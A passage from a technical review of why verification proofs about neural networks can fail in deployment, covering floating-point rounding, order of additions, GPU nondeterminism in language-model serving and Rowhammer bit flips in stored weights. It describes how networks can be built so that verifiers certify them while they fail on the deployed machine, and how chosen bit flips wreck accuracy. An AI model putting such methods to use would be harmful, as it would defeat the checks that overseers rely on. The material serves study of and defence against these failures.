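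Liu and colleagues had described almost the same situation with a sigmoid, a function whose output approaches 1 for large inputs. The optimized network returned exactly 1 and the reference returned slightly less, so rounding down gave 1 and 0. They treated this as a false alarm and filtered out similar cases. The two judgments are hard to reconcile, because in both cases a valid identity or approximation changes the last digits and a later step magnifies the change. Developers' responses also vary. PyTorch's developers fixed another bug reported by Reprise, in which a later division magnified a tiny error, but declined one report of a wrong result as "not planned".

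Most fuzzers avoid arguments about small differences by ignoring them. OPERA and OATest report a difference only if it exceeds 0.001, and Reprise requires it to exceed both 0.001 and 1% of the value. A score that should be 10 but comes out as 10.09 would pass Reprise's check. If every score could be wrong by 0.09, the margin condition would require a margin above 0.18. The tolerance is also not a proved bound δ on the difference.

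Cano and colleagues found that a false-alarm rate of just 5% was enough to make compiler engineers start ignoring reports. They therefore made their reference program imitate some of the TPU's behaviour, such as approximating exponentials and replacing extremely small numbers with 0. This makes real compiler faults easier to recognize. But although Google's tests count those approximations as correct, a proof that assumes standard floating-point arithmetic still has to account for them.

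*TENSURE (2026)*, a fuzzer for sparse tensor compilers, currently uses a loose tolerance, which could hide subtle bugs. Its developers plan to add integer-only tests, so that rounding cannot explain any difference. Such tests should catch errors like the duplicated write at position 261, but they could easily miss Google's rounding bug. Every whole number up to 2,048 fits exactly in fp16, so for those inputs the correct remainder is 0, and the faulty kernel also returns 0.

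## Rounding and the order of additions

Even a correct compiler may add up a list of numbers in a different order from the original program, and the order affects the rounding. Consider this sum in fp64, a 64-bit format with 53 significand bits:

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³.

The exact answer is 1. Adding in the written order gives 0, as with 16,777,216 in fp32, because the next fp64 number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives 1.

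Szász and colleagues use sums like this to show why practical soundness is harder to achieve. This sum has only one possible result if the deployment environment E fixes the order of additions, but if E allows any order, the result can be 0 or 1, and a practically sound verifier has to cover both.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation passes ranges through a network. To add two ranges, the verifier adds their lower bounds together and their upper bounds together. Multiplying a range by a negative weight swaps its bounds.

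The verifier's arithmetic also rounds, so a careful verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Its range then always contains the exact answer, which makes the verifier sound for the theoretical model.

Suppose such a verifier analyses the sum above. If it adds the numbers in the written order, 2⁵³ + 1 becomes the range from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, and the subtraction leaves the range from 0 to 2, which contains both possible results. If it subtracts first, no step needs rounding, and both bounds are exactly 1. These bounds are correct for the theoretical model, but a machine that adds in the written order returns 0, which lies outside them.

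Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the deployed output when the verifier uses the same order of operations and precision as the deployed network. If two deployed values lie within the verifier's ranges, their exact sum lies between the sum of the lower bounds and the sum of the upper bounds. The machine rounds that exact sum to the nearest number it can represent, so the result cannot fall below the lower sum rounded down or rise above the upper sum rounded up. The same argument applies to each later operation, up to the output.

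The bounds can provably fail if the deployed network adds in a different order from the verifier or uses a different precision. For example, when both evaluate 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right, a verifier using fp64 gets exactly 1, while a network deployed in fp32 returns 0. The verifier's extra precision narrows its range, which then excludes the deployed result.

Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the numbers before adding them does not solve the problem either. Sorting gives the verifier the same range however the network lists the numbers, but the deployed machine may add them in another order. In each row of the table, sorting makes the verifier's calculation exact, so its range is a single number, but another order gives a different result in fp64.

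| Verifier's sorting rule | Numbers to add | Verifier's range | Result in another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest | 2⁵³, 1, −2⁵³ | exactly 1 | 0 |
| Highest to lowest | 2⁵³, −1, −2⁵³ | exactly −1 | 0 |
| Smallest absolute value first | 2⁵³, 1, 1 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ |
| Largest absolute value first | 2⁵³, 1, −2⁵³ | exactly 1 | 0 |

Adding the smallest absolute values first is common advice for reducing rounding error. Here it makes the verifier more accurate but does not reduce rounding error in the deployed network.

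### Why the worst order is hard to find

A verifier could in principle calculate the result for every order and report the lowest and highest, but there are usually too many orders to check. Three numbers can be added two at a time in three ways, ten numbers in about 34 million ways, and twenty in about 8 × 10²¹. A neuron that takes a 784-pixel image as input adds 784 products.

Szász and colleagues conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find the worst order. A related result in Kao and Wang's *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors* supports this. The paper studies how to find the best order. It scores each order by adding up the absolute values of its intermediate results, because each rounding error is at most a fixed fraction of the result it affects. Adding 8, 1 and −8 in that order gives the intermediate results 9 and 1,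 for a score of 10. Adding 8 and −8 first gives 0 and 1, for a score of 1, so the worst-case error is ten times smaller.

Kao and Wang proved that finding the order with the lowest score is NP-hard when the list contains both positive and negative numbers. Fast methods find the best order when all the numbers have the same sign, but the products in a neural network usually include both signs.

Kao and Wang's theorem does not prove that the verifier's problem is hard, because it is about finding the order of additions with the smallest bound on the error. The verifier needs the worst order, judged by the actual results.

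### A network that reacts to its environment

To show that the problem affects real verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier so that its behavior depends on the precision or order of its additions. Part of the network computes a quantity that has a known value in one environment and, because of rounding, a different value in another. The rest of the network responds to that difference.

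With the same weights, the altered network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so the network was systematically choosing wrong answers in the second environment.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none was practically sound. The attack can make even a verifier that calculates perfectly certify a network that fails on the machine that runs it. Jia and Rinard exploited a separate weakness, errors in the verifiers' own arithmetic, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. An accuracy test would reveal the attack only if it were run in the environment where the network fails.

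Attackers can also build networks whose behaviour changes after quantization or compilation.

### An error bound that holds for every order

A verifier can account for every order of additions by allowing for the largest rounding error that any order could cause. Numerical analysts have a standard formula that bounds this error, so the verifier doesn't need to find the worst order.

Let u be the unit roundoff, the largest relative error that rounding a single result can cause. With p significand bits, u = 2⁻ᵖ, so u is 2⁻²⁴ in fp32 and 2⁻⁸ in bf16. Let s be the exact sum of the n products x₁y₁ to xₙyₙ, and ŝ the computed sum. If nothing overflows or underflows and nu is less than 1, then

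|ŝ − s| ≤ nu / (1 − nu) × (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|).

The formula holds because at most n roundings affect each product. Each rounding multiplies the product by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, so its contribution to the total changes by a fraction of at most about nu. Murray notes that this holds for any order of additions.

The formula uses the absolute values of the products, so it also holds for sums in which large numbers cancel. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the absolute values add up to about 2⁵⁴, and the formula allows an error of about 6. The exact answer is 1, so the range runs from about −5 to 7 and includes both 0 and 1.

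The table gives the formula's first factor for a sum of 4,096 products, a plausible number for one neuron in a language model.

| Format used for the additions | nu for n = 4,096 | nu / (1 − nu) |
|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| fp32 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| fp16 | 2 | no bound |
| bf16 | 16 | no bound |

Suppose a score is the sum of 4,096 products whose absolute values add up to 50. In fp32, the rounding error in this sum is at most 50 × 0.00024, or about 0.012. If the same limit holds for every score, and the inputs to this last layer are exact, a margin above 0.024 is safe whatever the order of the additions. Errors from earlier layers would increase the margin needed.

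In bf16, nu is 16, so the condition nu < 1 fails and the formula does not apply. Murray uses a version of the factor that is valid for any n, (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, but here it comes to about 8.6 million, and an error bound that large relative to the products is useless to the verifier.

The large errors that the formula allows can actually occur. If a machine adds 4,096 ones in bf16 one at a time, the total reaches 256 and stays there, because the next bf16 number after 256 is 258 and 257 rounds back to 256. If the machine adds the ones in pairs, then adds the pairs in pairs, and so on, every intermediate result is a power of two and the answer is exactly 4,096. The two results differ by a factor of 16, although no large numbers cancel and nobody designed the input to cause errors.

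Accelerators can also multiply numbers in a 16-bit format and add the products in fp32. The fp32 row of the table then applies to the additions, apart from one final rounding if the chip converts the total back to 16 bits. To choose the right bound, a user therefore needs to know the format of the chip's running totals as well as that of the weights. Murray's method does not yet model such mixed arithmetic.

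### Typical errors and the cost of the worst case

Actual rounding errors are usually much smaller than the worst case, because some roundings go up and others go down. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), a paper on testing low-precision GPU kernels, describes a bound based on this. If individual rounding errors behave like independent random variables with mean zero, the total error grows roughly with √n instead of n. The factor n·u then becomes about λ√n·u, where a larger λ makes the bound more likely to hold.

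For 4,096 products in fp32 and λ = 6, the factor is about 0.000023, a tenth of the worst-case figure. The chance that the error exceeds this bound is at most about 1 in 8,000. In bf16, the same λ gives λ√n·u = 1.5, so the bound still allows an error larger than the sum of the absolute values.

*A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) uses a more cautious λ of about 9. With that value, λ√n·u reaches 1 at about 810 terms in bf16, 52,000 in fp16 and 3.5 trillion in fp32. For a sum of 4,096 terms, the probabilistic bound is therefore useful in fp16, where the worst-case formula gives no bound, but not in bf16.

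The probabilistic bound suits ordinary networks better than hostile ones because it assumes that rounding errors are independent. Experiments have confirmed the bound on random data, but an attacker who chooses the weights can violate that assumption by making the errors add up instead of cancelling. A proof meant to cover untrusted networks therefore needs the worst-case bound.

Using the worst-case bound means certifying fewer inputs, and how many fewer depends on the verifier. Murray's certifier and ERAN, another public tool, both allow for rounding, and Murray compared them on five fp32 image classifiers. For each tool, Murray counted the correctly classified images that it certified without allowing for rounding, and how many of those it still certified after allowing for it.

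Murray's certifier kept between 98.3% and 99.9% of these images on four of the networks and 76.6% on the fifth, the CIFAR-10 classifier. ERAN kept 99.6% on MNIST but 70.0%, 35.4%, 7.3% and 1.3% on the other four, even though the set-up counted only part of ERAN's fp32 rounding. ERAN's analysis adds a rounding allowance to each product, and these allowances accumulate across the width and depth of the network. Murray's certifier adds a single error term to the final margin. In fp64, neither tool lost any certified images.

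### Altered networks and ordinary ones

The networks that Szász and colleagues used in their attacks are contrived, so one could reasonably ask whether the problem ever affects networks trained in good faith. Murray's experiments provide evidence on both sides.

Murray started with three fp32 classifiers that nobody had tampered with and a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic. The certifier was formally proven correct and did its own calculations exactly, so any failure had to come from rounding in the network. Murray searched for pairs of inputs that were close enough for the certificate to cover both but that the deployed network classified differently. The search stopped after finding 30 pairs for each network. The distances between the paired inputs ranged from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, while the standard distances for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3.

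A second search, using real test images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, found no failures at the standard distances. For these networks, the exact-arithmetic certificates seem reliable in practice, because the rounding errors are tiny and most images pass the certifier's check by a comfortable margin.

Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger, while the exact calculation barely changed. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates at the standard distance. It refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for an altered network that classifies pictures of clothing, and 370 (7.9%) for the altered CIFAR-10 network. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss failures.

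The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because its calculations do not include rounding. Murray's own certifier, which does include rounding, certified nothing at the standard distances for the altered networks.

The objection is therefore persuasive for a developer who trains and deploys a network in fp32 and trusts everybody who handles the weights. It is much weaker for somebody who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a stranger, because an attacker then has both the opportunity and a reason to build a contrived network. Jia and Rinard describe this use.

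The objection also weakens at lower precision. When Murray ran the three unaltered networks in fp16, the failing pairs were between about 0.0004 and 0.009 apart. The largest distance is only about a sixteenth of the smallest standard distance, but thousands of times larger than the distances in fp32.

### Inputs that change class by accident

Rounding can also change an answer even when the network and input are unchanged. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) studied GPU programs that can add numbers in a different order on each run, because parallel units finish their parts of a sum at different times.

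The first experiment used a simple classifier that adds 1,000 products and chooses one of two classes according to whether the total reaches a threshold. The inputs started exactly on the boundary between the classes and moved away in steps of 10⁻¹². Some deliberate rearrangements of the products still changed the class until the input was 2,400 steps away. In 1,000 ordinary runs on an NVIDIA H100, the class stopped changing after 700 steps.

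Between 700 and 2,400 steps, another order of additions could change the answer, but repeated testing would have suggested that it was stable because some changes appeared as rarely as once in 1,000 identical runs. Beyond 2,400 steps, no tested rearrangement changed the answer, as the margin condition predicts for inputs far enough from the boundary.

A second program on the same GPU can make the rare addition orders more common. Shanmugavelu and colleagues searched for a background job that would push the classifier towards a chosen class, and it succeeded in at least 82.7% of runs for inputs close enough to the boundary. They point out that cloud customers who share a GPU could trigger the same effect by accident.

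The effect was smaller in trained networks. The main test used graph neural networks, which classify linked items by adding up information from each item's neighbours. The table shows how many of 500 items the networks classified correctly, averaged over 100 trained networks. The targeted attack alters the inputs to bring them closer to the boundary.

| Order of additions | Unaltered inputs | Inputs after a targeted attack |
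|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 405 | 316 |
| Influenced by a background job | 403 | 303 |
| Worst order found by a search | 402 | 298 |

The differences are modest, and the results for individual networks varied by a similar amount. But the differences all lower the score, so a robustness test that uses one fixed order can overstate how well a network resists attack. The effect was larger on attacked inputs, as expected, because the attack had already removed most of their margin.

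The search in the last row uses gradients to look for an order of additions that causes a mistake. It finds such orders much faster than repeated runs do, but it is a heuristic, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

This variation also makes it hard for regulators and engineers to know which result they are approving. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, warn that it can prevent the certification of commercial products. A verifier that allows for every order of addition would not certify inputs near the boundary, and the user would have to decide what the system should do with them.

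## GPU kernels, batch size and outputs that vary between runs

A language model scores every token that could come next, and at temperature 0 it always picks the one with the highest score. The same prompt can still produce different answers between runs, even when the weights, the software and the GPU stay the same.

### Random thread order or changing batches

The common explanation is that parallel cores finish their parts of a sum at different times, so the order of additions can vary from run to run. This happens in the programs that Shanmugavelu and colleagues studied.

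In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) found that timing does not explain the variation in language models' outputs. They multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. A forward pass, one run of the network from input to scores, usually contains no additions whose order depends on timing. Most kernels compute enough separate sums that each core can handle whole sums, and a kernel that splits a sum across cores can combine the parts in a fixed order.

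The forward pass therefore repeats exactly if the server processes the same batch, but users cannot control who else is sending requests. A busy server groups more requests together, and many kernels add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. These kernels lack batch invariance, the property that a request's output does not depend on the other requests processed with it. The number of other users' requests can change an answer, though their text does not leak into it.

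In one test, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a 2,048-row batch. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. Each result is a sum of products whose absolute values add up to about 2 billion, so the difference is less than one part in a million of that total. Running the test again on the same GPU and software gives the same difference.

### How a kernel chooses the order of additions

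Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. A kernel usually divides the output into tiles and gives each tile to one core, which computes all the sums in that tile. A 1,024 × 1,024 output divided into 128 × 128 tiles gives 64 tiles, but an H100 has more than 110 such cores, so almost half of them would be idle. To use the idle cores, the kernel may split each sum among several cores, a technique called split-K because K is the usual name for the number of products in each sum.

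*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a row of four numbers and two cores. If the row is alone in its batch, the kernel splits it and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each core takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. For the fp32 values 16,777,216, 1, 1 and −16,777,216, the split sum is 1 and the unsplit sum is 0, while the exact answer is 2.

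The order of additions can also change inside a core. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply whole tiles with a single instruction, and instructions for different tile sizes may add the products in different orders. When a batch is too small to fill a large tile, the fastest kernel may use an instruction for a smaller tile or no tensor cores.

Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, also adds over the preceding text. A kernel might always split this sum into four equal parts. If the server processes a 1,000-token prompt in one pass, the parts start every 250 tokens, even for the 500th token. If the model generates the 500th token itself, only 500 tokens exist and the parts start every 125 tokens, so the kernel adds the terms for that token in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab kept the size of each part constant instead of the number of parts, so a boundary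 at position 256 stays there in both cases.

Attention can therefore give different results even when a request runs alone. Servers save work by keeping a key-value (KV) cache of intermediate results for text they have already processed. Reusing these results changes how many tokens a forward pass computes. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this effect by sending requests one at a time, so that changes in the batch cannot explain a difference between cached and uncached runs.

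### One prompt, 80 answers

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The two choices must have had nearly equal scores, so a small rounding difference could reverse their order. The 992 matching answers split at later tokens.

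The researchers next switched to batch-invariant kernels, which use the same order of additions at every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical.

A single changed token usually changes the rest of the answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer often agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch of matching tokens.

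Rounding changes some token probabilities more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities on NVIDIA and Huawei GPUs. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly between runs, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. The softmax formula predicts this pattern. If a token's score shifts by a small amount d, its probability p changes by about p(1 − p)d, which is 0.25d when p is 0.5 but only 0.01d when p is 0.99. The variation also affects outputs above temperature 0, where the model samples tokens according to these probabilities.

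### The cost of batch invariance

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the size of the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, an open-source serving engine. Zhao and colleagues found that throughput on larger models could fall by up to 74%.

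In SGLang, one request that needs deterministic output slows the whole batch, because every request in it must then use the slower deterministic kernels. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and only one needed determinism, throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

A deterministic mode may also work for one model and fail for another. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang by changing the batch, dividing prompts into different chunks and reusing cached text. It also compared scores computed during generation with scores for the same tokens computed as part of a prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched bit for bit in every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, it matched in none of the 90 comparisons that changed the chunks. Every SGLang configuration also had mismatches. Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug,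 since a mode built to handle changing batches may come with no guarantee about chunks.

### GPU type, GPU count and precision

Other parts of the deployment environment besides batch size also affect the order of additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The number of GPUs matters because each one computes part of many sums, and the GPUs then add their parts together.

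The largest variation came from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In bf16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points, so the best and worst set-ups must have differed by at least six correct answers. In fp32, all 12 set-ups had the same accuracy.

The small test exaggerates the effect on accuracy, since each of its questions is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, more than 90% of the same model's bf16 answers diverged between set-ups, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 1.04 points. Evidently, either most of the differently worded answers still reached the same result or the changes cancelled out. In fp32, 2.2% of the answers diverged.

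Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to thread scheduling, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes them as an example of this common explanation. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because it changed the batch size and hardware instead of repeating runs in the same setup.

Running everything in fp32 takes roughly twice as much memory and time as bf16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in bf16 and converts each weight matrix to fp32 before using it. LayerCast does every calculation in fp32 but uses 34% less memory than full fp32. In their tests, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

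### Fixing the order across GPUs

LayerCast makes rounding differences smaller but leaves the order of additions to NVIDIA's library, which chooses different kernels on different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse to keep that order fixed. Its kernels follow four rules, and the researchers measured the effect of breaking each one.

| Rule | Common practice | Result of breaking the rule |
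|---|---|---|
| Use only standard fp32 multiply-and-add instructions | Use tensor cores, whose internal arithmetic differs between generations | None of 9 test multiplications matched on all three GPUs |
| No automatic tuning | Time several settings on the local GPU and keep the fastest | The GPUs chose the same setting for 3 of 9 multiplications |
| Split each sum at fixed points and add the parts in a fixed order | Add the parts as the cores finish | 50 runs gave 50 different results in 15 of 18 cases |
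| Use the same order for every batch of up to 64 rows | Adapt the kernel to the batch | With NVIDIA's library, a row's result changed at 11 of 12 batch sizes |

The third rule shows that the timing explanation is correct for some kernels. A split-K kernel written in the common way adds results in whatever order the cores finish, so its output varies randomly between runs.

With all four rules, ReproFuse's linear layers, which perform most of a model's arithmetic, gave bit-identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. LayerCast's results did not match across all three in any of the seven tests. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast end to end, because it reads the weights from memory in 16 bits and converts them inside the kernel, while LayerCast first writes an fp32 copy to memory and then reads twice as many bytes.

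Cooper and colleagues then compared full answers from three models on four sets of questions. Without correction, 31% to 100% of the answers differed between at least two of the GPUs. With LayerCast, the figure was at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, it was zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the other, a single problem diverged because the top two candidates for one token tied exactly on the H100 but were separated by a margin of 0.0000038 on the other GPUs.

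They traced that tie to the attention kernel. ReproFuse does not cover attention, normalization or the code that picks tokens, so its guarantee applies only to the linear layers. ReproFuse also changes its fixed order at 65 rows, where it switches to a kernel designed for long prompts.

The researchers also measured the margin between the two highest scores for 2.6 million generated tokens. It was below 0.1 for about 1% of them and below 0.001 for about one in 10,000. The number of tokens that rounding could change is roughly proportional to the size of the rounding difference. Rounding ten times finer therefore causes about ten times fewer changes, but only exact agreement rules them out.

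### Correcting or reproducing the ordinary kernels

Most standard kernels treat every row in a batch alike, even if they change the order of their operations when the batch size changes. At a fixed batch size, each row therefore gets the same result wherever it sits in the batch. Gond and colleagues use this property in LLM-42, which keeps the fast kernels and corrects the occasional token that changes.

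The server generates a short run of tokens, such as 64, in batches of changing size. It then processes those tokens again in a pass that always has the same size. This check is fast because the tokens already exist, so the GPU can process them all at once. If the tokens from both passes match, the server sends them to the user. If they don't, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the fixed-size pass, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the cached results with those from the fixed-size pass, so that small differences do not carry over.

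The best length for a run of tokens depends on how often tokens change. In a test with changing traffic, recomputing discarded tokens added 6.8% to the work with runs of 32 tokens and 46.4% with runs of 256. Very short runs waste time on frequent checks, so LLM-42 checks short runs from several requests together. In the example with 11 requests, the server processed 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 it reached with ordinary processing. The prototype cannot share cached text between requests.

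Zhao and colleagues avoid the second pass by controlling the batch. Their server processes each prompt alone, then pads every generation batch to the same size with dummy entries. This gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. They do not promise the same output on different hardware or kernel versions. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch size and keeps the standard kernels.

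An auditor may instead want to reproduce a calculation without the original GPU. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how NVIDIA's tensor cores add and round by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. Ampere chips, such as the A100, add eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while Hopper chips, such as the H100, add all sixteen at once. Both drop extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

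Suppose the first two products are 1 and −1, the ninth is 2⁻²⁸ and the others are zero. On Ampere, the two large products cancel before the chip adds the small one, so these rules give 2⁻²⁸. On Hopper, the chip lines up the small product with the large ones and drops it, so the result is 0. Cooper and colleagues found a matching pattern when they allowed tensor cores. The A100 and the L40S agreed with each other in all nine tests, and neither agreed with the H100 in any of them. Badash and colleagues had found that the tensor cores of the A100 and the L40S work alike.

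Hawkeye imitates these rules on an ordinary processor, and it matched the GPUs exactly on 100,000 random 16 × 16 matrix multiplications. Hawkeye took about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in a 16-bit format. At that speed, the matrix multiplications in a 7-billion-parameter model would take about five seconds per token, or well over an hour for a 1,000-token answer. That may be acceptable for an occasional audit. Badash and colleagues have not yet reproduced a whole model, which would also require imitating attention and the way each kernel divides its sums.

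### What a fixed environment gives a verifier

For a language model, the deployment environment E includes the chip, the libraries, the server's load and the state of its cache. When several programs share a GPU, E can also include the resources each program receives, a problem that *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026) addresses. Unless the operator fixes all of these, each prompt has several possible answers.

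A safety test that runs each prompt once records only one of those answers, and repeated runs can still miss a rare one. If a server gives a certain answer in 8 of every 1,000 runs, as with "New York City", there is a 45% chance that 100 independent runs will never produce it. That variation was harmless, but a model could also vary between refusing and complying when its scores for the two are nearly equal.

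Fixing E gives each prompt a single answer at temperature 0. A verifier can then use the same precision and order of additions as the deployed network, so that its interval bounds provably contain the deployed output. An auditor can also rerun a request and compare the results bit for bit. A mismatch would mean that the model, the settings or the software had changed, because server load would no longer affect the output.

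Qin and colleagues define deterministic inference as producing the same bits for the same prompt and settings, and they state that a deterministic system can still produce scores that differ from those of the intended model. The XLA kernel that skipped two conversions returned 0 every time, so repeating the run would not have exposed the error.

*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two deterministic systems can give different outputs for the same input. A developer who switches from one to the other needs a new proof or a margin large enough to cover the difference.

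## Bit flips in stored weights

A proof about a neural network applies to one fixed set of weights. In a running system, those weights are stored as electric charges in memory chips, where the same copy may stay for weeks. If a single stored bit changes, the network that runs is no longer the verified one, even if the compiler, the kernels and the order of additions all match the verifier's assumptions.

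Hardware faults can flip bits by accident, which *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) mentions as a concern in avionics and space electronics. People can also flip bits deliberately. Reading one row of memory cells very often makes charge leak from the neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker who can run a program on the same chip may thus change data that the program has no permission to write. Hashing the weight file before loading it does not detect these changes in memory, because the file stays intact.

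### How much one bit can change

The table shows what happens to an fp32 weight of 0.5 when one of its bits flips.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest significand bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest stored significand bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The highest exponent bit is 0 for every weight between −2 and 2, which includes most weights in most networks. Flipping it to 1 multiplies a typical weight with magnitude below 1 by 2¹²⁸ in fp32 and by 2¹⁶ in fp16, where 0.5 becomes 32,768. Flips in the significand rarely matter. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) reports that these flips caused a negligible number of errors in three fp32 networks.

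Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage from a bit flip. The bits stand for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the sign bit stands for −128. Flipping the sign bit of 85 gives 85 − 128 = −43. If the scale is 0.01, the weight changes from 0.85 to −0.43, a shift of 128 times the scale. The scale is usually the largest absolute weight in the layer divided by 127, so a single flip can move a weight by at most 128/127 of that largest value.

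That is still enough to change a prediction. Suppose this weight connects a hidden neuron with the value 3 to one class's score. The product falls from 2.55 to −1.29, so the score drops by 3.84. Since no other score changes, the prediction stays the same if that class was ahead by more than 3.84, but many correct predictions have smaller margins.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Most random flips do little harm to a quantized network. One of the most thorough tests, *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024), injected faults into the registers of a chip running a network with 1-bit numbers. About 95% of the faults did not affect the output, and about 0.12% caused critical errors. Registers hold temporary values, so this is only indirect evidence about stored weights.

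*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that checks whether flipping bits in any one parameter (a weight or a bias) can change a network's answer. It was tested on an 8-bit digit classifier with 8,280 parameters, using 20 images. On average, it proved that no single flip in 99.7% of the parameters could change the answer, which left about 25 parameters per image. For every image, a single flip in at least one of those remaining parameters did change the answer. A random flip would almost always miss the dangerous parameters, but an attacker can look for them.

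*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) examined 19 image classifiers and found that most had at least one parameter in which flipping a particular bit removed more than 90% of the accuracy. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) uses a quantized network's gradients to search for its most damaging bits. *DeepHammer* (Yao and colleagues, 2020) adapts that search to real memory, where any given cell may flip in only one direction or not at all. Zhang, Huang and colleagues cite later work that attacked a quantized network with an average of only one well-chosen flip.

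### Experiments on GPU memory

The early attacks on real hardware flipped bits in the main memory of ordinary computers. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer flips in the memory of a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA A6000. They found only eight flippable bits in the four sections of memory they tested. They used individual flips to corrupt the fp16 weights of five ImageNet classifiers, trying 50 placements for each flip and reporting the worst result.

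| Model | Accuracy before | After one flip in the highest exponent bit | After one flip in the significand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy, so the exponent flip left all five networks about as accurate as random guessing. Eight random placements were enough, on average, to remove more than 99% of the accuracy. The same experiment did little damage to fp32 networks because none of the eight flippable bits lined up with the highest exponent bit of an fp32 weight.

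An ordinary accuracy test would expose damage this large but could miss a chosen flip that changes only a few answers.

*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reviews earlier attacks on language models that caused accuracy to collapse, in one case with a single bit flip. A corrupted weight affects every later answer, whereas a flip in the key-value cache affects only the requests that share that part of the cache, and a checksum on the weights would not detect it.

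A bit flip can also hit the program instead of its data. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) describes cases in which a single flipped bit in a compiled network's machine code ruined its results even though the weights were still correct. In one example, the flip turned filler bytes into instructions.

### Error-correcting memory

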